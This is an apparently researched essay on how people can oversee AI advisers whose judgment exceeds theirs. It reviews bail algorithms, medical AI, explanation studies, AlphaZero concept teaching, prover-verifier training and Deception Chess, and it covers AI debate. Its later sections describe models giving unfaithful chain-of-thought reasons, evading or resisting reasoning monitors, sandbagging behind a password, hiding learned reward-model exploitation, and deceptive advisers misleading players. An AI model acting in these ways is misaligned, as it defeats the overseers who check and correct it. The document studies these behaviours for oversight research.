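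Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail because the judge overrode the algorithm, so nobody knew whether they would have misbehaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released more people than others. Suppose, among defendants below a certain risk score, 10% misbehave when judges release 80% of them and 11% misbehave when judges release 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives 12%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released all of them. Angelova and colleagues repeated this at many different scores. The result depends on the extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

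About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, an improvement from human judgment that is now hard to find in chess.

The better judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and similar politics. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

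The better judges differed from the worse ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also relied too much on weak clues, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges, but not the better ones, became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

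Angelova and colleagues supported this account with their own version of Goldberg's method. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the same facts the algorithm used. The worse judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had, so whatever they added to those facts was mostly noise. The better judges beat their model, so they were adding something useful. A laboratory could use this comparison to decide which overseers should have the power to override an AI adviser, if it had enough decisions with known outcomes. It may make only a few comparable decisions a year, though, while a bail court has thousands of cases.

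People may also follow or reject a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail decisions 40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A manager under pressure to release a new model might likewise welcome an AI system's judgment that the model is safe, because the manager could cite that judgment later.

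### Doctors working with AI

The old formulas used a handful of facts, but newer experiments give people the output of machine-learning systems, whose reasoning is usually much harder to follow. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, humans and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the human was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI system when the system was stronger. They also did worse on decisions than on tasks such as writing. An overseer deciding whether to accept the verdict of an AI system with better judgment would be in the least promising group on both counts.

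A radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) helps explain these losses. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Angelova and colleagues report that the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own views and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. They concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI system than to have them work on it together.

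More recent trials with language models show clearer benefits for doctors, but doctors using a model still don't clearly outperform the model alone. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with the usual resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2025) had doctors and an AI system diagnose cases separately, then had the system summarize where they agreed and disagreed. The doctors' accuracy rose from 75% to 82% or 85%, depending on who went first. The system alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the doctors' accuracy with its help. Written cases probably favor the system, because someone has already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

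The best results from actual practice come from Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women, which divided the work between radiologists and an AI system. In one group, the system sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those at highest risk. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per thousand women appeared between screenings in the AI group, against 1.76 in the other. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the AI group did at least as well with 44% fewer readings. The system never decided alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

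### When the system has learned the wrong pattern

The case for following a better judge depends on its record still holding when people act on its verdicts. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a project from the 1990s in which it would not have held. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

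The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low. The team decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had thought to look for.

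Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mistake, since asthma patients there really did die less often. The team found it because a legible model had learned the rule from the same data, and someone who knew medicine read it. An AI adviser on safety could make a similar mistake. Suppose that models with long lists of reported problems had rarely caused harm because their developers watched them closely. An adviser trained on those cases might recommend watching such models less.

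Systems have also lost accuracy when doctors used them in new places. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on images from other hospitals. The networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped a network predict pneumonia without detecting any sign of it in the lungs.

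In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a system that hundreds of hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, had reported that it would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76% of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A hospital can discover such a failure by comparing the system's predictions with what happened to its own patients. An overseer of alignment research can make the same comparison for an AI's verdicts on experiments that are quick to run, but would often have no outcomes to compare with its verdicts about safety.

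### Losing the skill to override

Even an overseer who is good at spotting such failures may get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still performed without AI.

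The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. It also concerned a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, and nobody has measured whether research judgment fades in the same way. But the Polish centres could notice the decline only because their doctors still did some of the work unaided. A research team could keep a similar record by having members write down their rankings of some proposals before they see the system's.

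## Asking the system for its reasons

An overseer who doesn't want to follow a verdict blindly can ask the system to explain it. In the opening case, the system gave the team three sentences about sample size and cost, which didn't account for the ranking. Suppose the team asks again, and the system answers that the second experiment's signal will appear whenever the model is unsure, whether or not it is lying. The system points to twenty old transcripts in which this happened. The team can read them in an afternoon, so this explanation helps it check the verdict.

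The system could instead show the researchers forty past pairs of experiments in which the same weakness decided the comparison, until they began to spot it. That would teach them a concept they could use on new pairs without the system's help. Or it could write a fluent explanation that the team could neither check nor learn from, which might only make them more confident in the ranking.

### Making a verdict cheaper to check

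*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, tries to explain why studies of AI explanations had produced mixed results. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer. An accurate, readable account of how the system reached its answer may not let them do this.

The benefit of asking for reasons depends on how long it takes to check a verdict. Suppose an adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and acting on a wrong verdict wastes 40 hours of work. A check that always exposes a wrong verdict would prevent 4 hours of wasted work on average. A team that needs 10 hours to check a verdict unaided should therefore skip the check and accept the risk, but it should check every time if an explanation cuts the checking to one hour.

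Experiments with mazes support this argument. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI system. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice on hard mazes, because tracing a highlighted route took much less work than searching for one. They had no such effect on easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves with little effort.

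In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) used tasks more ordinary than mazes. People judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than either people or systems alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether right or wrong.

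An explanation with that effect can still look useful in a study. In the earlier example, the adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100 and the overseer on 70, and they disagree on 34. Suppose the overseer accepts the adviser's answer in 60% of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. The overseer will get 82 questions right. If fluent explanations raise the acceptance rate to 80%, the score rises to 86, even though the overseer is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An instruction to trust the adviser more would have done the same. Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI system outperformed both the people and the team. They avoided this problem by choosing people and an AI system that were about equally accurate, since accepting more answers from an equally accurate adviser doesn't improve the score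 on average.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence from two trivia tournaments, in which teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. On some questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The humans said nitrogen. One system used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept its answer. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check both explanations in seconds.

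Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players also trusted explanations because of features, such as quotations, that did not predict whether the system was right. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question did predict it, but they take more effort to assess. When the humans and a system disagreed, choosing an answer by the system's confidence score was hardly better than chance.

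The players and AI systems did better together than either did alone, but Gor and colleagues had commissioned questions on which people and machines would have different weaknesses. The humans also missed a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time when one AI teammate shared their wrong answer. An overseer who asks two systems for reasons could similarly accept the wrong explanation because it matches their own view.

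A team can check the reasons for some research verdicts this way. If a system predicts that an experiment will fail because the test questions were in the training data, someone can search the data. But no explanation will let a team verify in an afternoon that one research direction will achieve more than another over four months. Fok and Weld think most decisions are like the second example, and that no method of explanation will therefore help much.

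Readers often lack what they need to check a system's finished research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without those records, a reader can't tell whether the system chose its best result from many attempts, even if its paper is clear.

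If checking isn't possible, a good explanation may do harm by making the overseer feel in control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A safety officer who signs off on a model because the system's report reads well is in that position.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

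An overseer who can't check a verdict may still be able to learn the skill behind it. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas inside the program that human players did not have, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

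AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. To find an idea, the researchers took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with one that it had considered and rated lower. They ignored cases where the two had similar ratings, because the choice might have been arbitrary. At each step *t*, they recorded the activity inside one layer of the network, a list of numbers written z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for the worse one. They then looked for a list of weights *v* that solved this problem:

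minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

The condition requires whatever *v* measures to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation as in the alternative. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights, pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the idea compact. If AlphaZero's plan seemed to be to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred continuation with worse ones that branched off a few moves later, which made it harder for an accidental pattern to satisfy every condition.

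Schut and colleagues filtered the results of this procedure because most of them could be familiar or useless to chess players. To test for novelty, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of patterns in two of the later layers, and the researchers kept ideas that depended on information found only in those games. To test whether an idea was teachable, they showed positions that illustrated it to another AI system that did not know it. They kept the idea if the system then learned more quickly to play such positions. Positions chosen with random weights did not speed up learning.

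For each remaining idea, the researchers collected chess positions in which the best continuation required it. In one, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that gives the opponent time to respond. According to the researchers, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They say that naming such an idea would oversimplify it.

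The grandmasters therefore learned from examples, without a written account of the idea. They first tried solving a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. Schut and colleagues counted how often the players chose AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

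All four players improved, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if each score were as likely to fall as to rise. But each player solved only about a dozen positions at each stage, so the smallest gain could be a single extra position. The study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, with no control group that studied ordinary AlphaZero games. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice with the format, or from learning that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves where a human would attack. The gains also don't show whether the players remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them.

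Even so, it is the clearest case of people learning part of a skill that the machine could not put into words. It also suggests a way to test whether a system's explanations can teach experts its research judgment. The explanations could be pairs of proposals that the system selected as examples of one pattern, together with their results. The experts would then rank the two proposals in each of several new pairs. They should be scored on how often they pick the proposal that worked, because agreeing with the system would show only that they had learned to imitate it.

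This would be harder in research than in chess. AlphaZero is known to be much stronger than its pupils, and its search supplies better and worse continuations for any position. A language model that ranks two proposals has no comparable search for researchers to examine, and it is expensive to obtain the outcomes that would show which of its patterns are worth learning. The pupils in the chess study were also among the few people most likely to learn from such examples, and an ordinary player might have seen no pattern.

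### Training a system to write reasons that others can check

Developers could also train a system to explain its answers in a form that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a language model only for correct final answers, and it became more accurate but harder to follow. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

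In a prover-verifier game, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller one called the verifier estimates whether they are correct. The researchers assign the prover either a helpful role, in which it should convince the verifier with correct solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it should do so with wrong ones. Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, then the prover learns to convince the improved verifier, and its new solutions go into the verifier's next round of training.

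The reward depends on *V′*, the amount by which the verifier scores a solution above or below the average for that problem. If *V′* is positive, the prover earns *V′* for a solution that fits its role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −*V′* for one that doesn't. If *V′* is zero or negative, it earns −1. For example, when a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gets 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A correct solution that scores no higher than average gets −1. The sneaky prover trains the verifier to catch increasingly subtle errors, which should stop the helpful prover from succeeding through persuasion alone.

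The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and its solutions became easier for people to judge, although no person took part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and considerably more of them were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

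They also think the tax might be avoidable. In their experiment, people had to check the same text that the model used to work out the answer. A developer could instead let one model reason in whatever way works best, then train a second model to turn the result into a readable argument. They expect this to be safer too, because training a model to make its reasoning look good may teach it to hide its intentions.

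The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the provers were weak and their solutions hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was strong but its solutions were still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as a cause. But if a verifier can be too weak for the method to work, a human may also be too weak to oversee a far more capable system this way.

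For research judgment, the need for known answers is the greater obstacle. A developer could use the pairs of methods that Wen and colleagues collected from conference papers, because each pair has a known winner. One prover would argue for the winner and another for the loser, and a small model would learn which argument to believe. Proposals for making AI systems safe have no known winners. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned where answers are known would carry over to subjects where they aren't, but they trained on only one set of problems and could not test this.

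Some judgments, such as recognizing a face, have no natural justification in words. If a system's research judgment is like that, rewarding it for convincing arguments might teach it to argue well for verdicts it reached in another way. Debate, which shows a judge two opposing arguments together, might expose some of these cases.

The method has not made illegible research a thing of the past, as OpenAI's unreadable mathematics showed two years later.

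### When the stated reasons did not produce the verdict

If a reader can check an argument completely, it doesn't matter how the system found it. A valid proof is still valid if the system guessed the theorem first. How the system reached its verdict matters when the reader can check only part of the argument and takes the rest as a report of the system's reasoning. Researchers call such a report faithful if it describes the reasons that produced the verdict.

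To test this, researchers can plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A), then asked a new one. The models chose (A) more often than they did without the pattern, but their explanations almost never mentioned it and instead argued for (A) from the content of the question.

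Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in about 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

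Another test changes the written reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Anthropic inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. An overseer with access to the model's reasoning could try this on a research verdict.

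Written reasoning can still help catch misbehavior despite these results. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but when the researchers made the hidden task hard enough to need several steps, the models had to work through it in writing, where a monitor could see it. In October 2025 Anthropic likewise reported that it had failed to train current models to reason about malicious tasks without being caught by a monitor that read both their reasoning and their output.

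This is less reassuring for research judgment than for sabotage, because planning to sabotage an experiment may require calculation, while sensing that one idea is better than another may not. The small model that kept calling the better idea "more recent" gave no reason that explains its accuracy. Such a system may give the overseer a false account of its reasons without intending to deceive.

Overseers cannot assume that the next generation of models will be as easy to monitor as the last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that an observer reading it is less able to detect misbehavior.

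### Getting at what a model doesn't say

Researchers can train a model to report on itself instead of relying on what it says unprompted. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model to change how it behaves. The adapter makes the model describe habits it has picked up in training.

The researchers began with Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, and made hundreds of copies, each trained to have a particular habit. One group followed simple decision rules, such as always buying the cheapest home. Others played down fire risks in their advice, or answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. Because the researchers knew what each copy had learned, they could write a correct self-description for it. They then trained a single adapter on many copies, so that any copy with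 the adapter attached would describe its habit correctly. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits that they had been trained not to admit. An AI investigator questioned each model using one tool and made ten guesses. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internal activity. The improvement is modest, and the test is generous because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong.

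The adapter's limits are clearer in a model with 52 related habits. Its creators had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Its answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers disclosed the aim behind all the habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Similarly, an overseer could learn about a system's preferences for short proposals and certain datasets and against human studies, without learning what aim those preferences serve.

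The reports also contain false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. Claims of some form of deliberate underperformance appeared in 33% of the answers. But similar claims appeared in 15.8% of answers from other models that had hidden habits but did not underperform on purpose. A single claim is a reason to investigate, but the investigator still has to confirm it from the model's behavior.

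Researchers could extend the method to research judgment by training copies of a model to rank proposals by known rules, such as preferring the cheaper experiment, and training an adapter to state each copy's rule. They could then attach the adapter to a system whose rule they don't know. If the system reports a preference for cheap experiments, they could check this by varying the costs in the proposals and seeing whether its rankings change.

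But a system's research judgment may come from its original training, and the adapter was worse at reporting habits the model already had before the researchers began. For two such habits, correct reports fell from 22% and 26% of answers to 8% and 10%. Without the adapter, no answers were correct, so the adapter still helped. Larger models may do better. In a separate series of models, accuracy on new examples of familiar kinds of habit rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest.

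All of this assumes that the model can put the relevant knowledge into words once it is trained to try. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied which of a model's internal representations it can express in words. If part of a model's judgment depends on representations it can't express, neither more questions nor a stronger incentive to be honest will reveal that part.

Chess offers a hint that a network can be skilled without relying on human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which are closer to the network's choice of move. The deeper layers may contain ideas that players have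 no name for, or they may have discarded information no longer needed to choose a move, in which case there would be less to put into words.

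## Hearing advisers who disagree and may mislead

An overseer who can't tell whether an explanation is sound can ask a second adviser to attack it. Suppose the team choosing between two experiments has another AI system argue for the one the first system ranked lower. The second system may point out a flaw in the first one's argument that nobody had thought to look for but that anyone on the team can confirm in a minute. The hope is that choosing between two advisers who try to expose each other takes less skill than assessing either one alone, much as Goldman's novice can watch how experts answer each other.

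Chess is a convenient place to try this, because an engine can show afterwards which advice was good.

### A chess oracle that may be hostile

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a chess player gets advice from an "oracle", an AI system that plays far better than the player but can only send messages. A friendly oracle wants the player to win, and a hostile one wants the player to lose. The player knows how likely each type is but not which one they have. Hostile oracles are common enough that a player who always obeyed would do worse than one who never listened. The experiment would test whether the player can find a better policy than ignoring the oracle.

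The plan was to train the player, both oracles and the opponent as AI systems, and later let humans take the player's place. Researchers would measure how likely a friendly oracle must be before the player starts to listen. It would be a worse result if players ignored all advice whenever that chance was below 40% than if they did so only below 20%. The player would pick a move first and could then only keep it or switch to a move the oracle suggested, so that researchers could check whether the advice made a difference.

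Sometimes it makes sense to follow an oracle that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors, and there is a 20% chance that the oracle is friendly and will point to it. A hostile oracle will point to an empty door. The player wins 20% of the time by opening the suggested door, but only about 9% of the time by opening any other door (80% divided among nine doors). Someone with a nearly lost chess position also has little to lose by listening, but an overseer deciding whether to release a new AI system usually has a great deal to lose.

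Good advice doesn't always prove that an oracle is friendly either. In another of the proposal's games, the player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle gives advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle can prove itself by pointing to the great prize first, because a hostile one would never give that away. But if the game also includes a door with a trap that works only when opened second, and the trap is much worse than the great prize is good, a hostile oracle will give away the prize to win the player's trust, so no first suggestion can prove that an oracle is friendly.

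The best chess move can look bizarre to a human, so a friendly oracle may have to suggest a weaker move that looks better to gain the player's trust. It can't earn that trust just by explaining itself, because a hostile oracle could give the same assurances. Miller and colleagues therefore suggested a variant in which the player hears both oracles and lets them debate. They described experiments for others to run and had no results themselves.

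### Two games of Deception Chess

In October 2023 Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, began recruiting people for a similar test, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested. A weak player would get advice from three stronger ones, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The opponent was supposed to be better than the player but worse than the advisers. The test was meant to show whether people could get useful alignment research from AI systems that might be lying to them.

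In the first game reported in *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), the player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers roughly 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser. The opponent was a chess program that Zane rated at 1200 to 1300. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent should score about 9% of the possible points on average. The player won after two and a half hours of discussion in an online chat.

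He won even though, at the end, he was 70% confident that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. He had concentrated on judging the moves, avoided positions that looked risky, and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He said the advisers suggested many moves that he could recognise as good but would not have considered himself.

The deceptive advisers also made mistakes. One planned to give honest advice for most of the game and betray the player late, but the chess program collapsed before he had the chance. Earlier, he had talked the player out of a queen move that Zane supported, using a made-up claim that the queen might get trapped. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so his most important lie saved the player from a possibly losing blunder. Zane faced the friendly oracle's problem near the end, when he recommended a pawn move leading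 to a simple winning endgame and the others were suspicious because it looked like a sacrifice.

Zane found the win encouraging but doubted it would carry over to AI systems. The skill gap was small, and a much better liar would be unlikely to correct an honest adviser's mistake by accident. It might also get many chances to deceive, and one success could be enough.

In the second game, the player was new to chess and all three advisers had ratings of about 1900 on the website Chess.com. The opponent was a program that the site rated at 1400, which was probably too high. The player lost. He made the decisive mistake when he was short of time and one of the deceptive advisers suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player took the rook and lost his queen on the next move. He said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who suggested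 the capture was lying.

So one player won while trusting a liar, and the other lost after taking advice from someone he later said he had known was a liar. Knowing who is honest is evidently different from knowing which advice to follow. Zane blamed the second loss mainly on lack of time, but he also worried about the wider skill gap. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with a beginner. Beyond that they had to argue from general strategy, and the honest adviser struggled to make his case sound better than the others'.

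Forum users disagreed about how to interpret this result. The beginner had sometimes misunderstood chess notation, which Zane considered a flaw in the test. One commenter replied that people overseeing much more capable AI systems will also be confused and rushed, so the test should include confusion. Another thought that such a player might have lost even with three honest advisers. Games with three honest advisers, or with none, would have helped to settle this, but the organiser ran only two games. These illustrate what can happen, but there are too few of them to show how often such results occur.

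Another objection was that a whole game gives the player too much help, because the player can see how earlier suggestions turned out and use that to decide how much to trust each adviser. A team choosing a four-month project may not get such feedback in time.

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) avoided this by using single positions. He wrote the arguments for two imaginary AI advisers, and readers tried to work out which move to play. In one position, they could question both advisers. A reader who did so at length put 75% on the adviser who turned out to be deceptive. The move he chose took him from two pawns ahead to two pawns behind in the engine's evaluation. He had checked several continuations with the honest adviser but never asked about the pawn capture that refuted the move.

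Under Willis's rules, the advisers answered only the reader's questions and could not respond to each other, so the honest adviser had no chance to point out the capture. In Willis's other position, the advisers did respond to each other, but they argued over a sequence of moves too long for most readers to follow. One reader first trusted the honest adviser, then changed sides because he couldn't verify its analysis and suspected a trick. Willis concluded that readers could not settle an argument about long sequences, and that both sides could appeal to general principles equally well.

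### How AI debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for humans to judge answers without checking long arguments in full. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge decides which system won. Developers would train the systems by rewarding the winner and penalizing the loser. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, the systems should learn to answer honestly.

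The debaters narrow the dispute so that the judge does not have to check everything. One makes an argument with several steps, and the other picks the step it thinks is false. They then argue about that step alone, breaking it into smaller steps and repeating the process until they reach something the judge can check directly.

Suppose a debater claims that White can force checkmate within 40 moves. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are around 10^118 sequences to consider. But the judge can have that debater play White and a second debater play Black, then look at the final position. If both debaters play perfectly, this single game shows whether the claim was true.

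*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the general result that debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size. A computer with unlimited time could solve these problems using memory that grows in the same way. Many of them are thought to be far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

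The result depends on ideal debaters and on a judge who never makes a mistake about the last step. In chess, the judge can see whether a king is in checkmate, but a debate about which safety experiment to run might end on whether a benchmark is a fair test of honesty, and researchers can be wrong about that. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* also argues that research should focus on learning, because showing that a judge can certify an answer doesn't show how to train a system to find it.

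### Why hidden information matters

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In many experiments, the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which shows how much a persuasive adviser can mislead the judge when nobody contradicts it.

The best early results came from experiments in which debaters knew something that the judge didn't. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with language models as debaters, who could support their claims with verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without the story or a debate. Weaker language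 models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

The judge in these experiments cannot see the text, and the debaters have an incentive to quote the parts that help their case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the text, so some of it comes from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

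Research overseers face both situations. If an AI system claims that an experiment was valid, the evidence against that claim may be in one of 50,000 transcripts that nobody has time to read, and an opponent could find it. But when the team ranks two one-page proposals, everyone has read them and the team still lacks the judgment to tell which will work. The experiments with hidden stories don't show that debate can supply that judgment.

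### Debate with human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and hid no text from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers recruited 507 people, and each person in the debate groups judged one debate. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

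Among people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports debate, but less strongly than it seems to, because the debate group started below 50% and would also have improved if everyone had replaced their first answer with a coin toss. The percentages match groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point difference in final accuracy.

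The judges' confidence was more useful. Across the debates, including those that groups later discussed, 61% of judgments were correct. Of the judgments made with at least 85% confidence, which were a little over a quarter of the total, 75% were correct. An overseer might therefore act on a debate only when it leaves the judges confident, and look for other evidence otherwise. Combining votes also helped. When groups weighted each vote by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussion after the debate did not improve it further.

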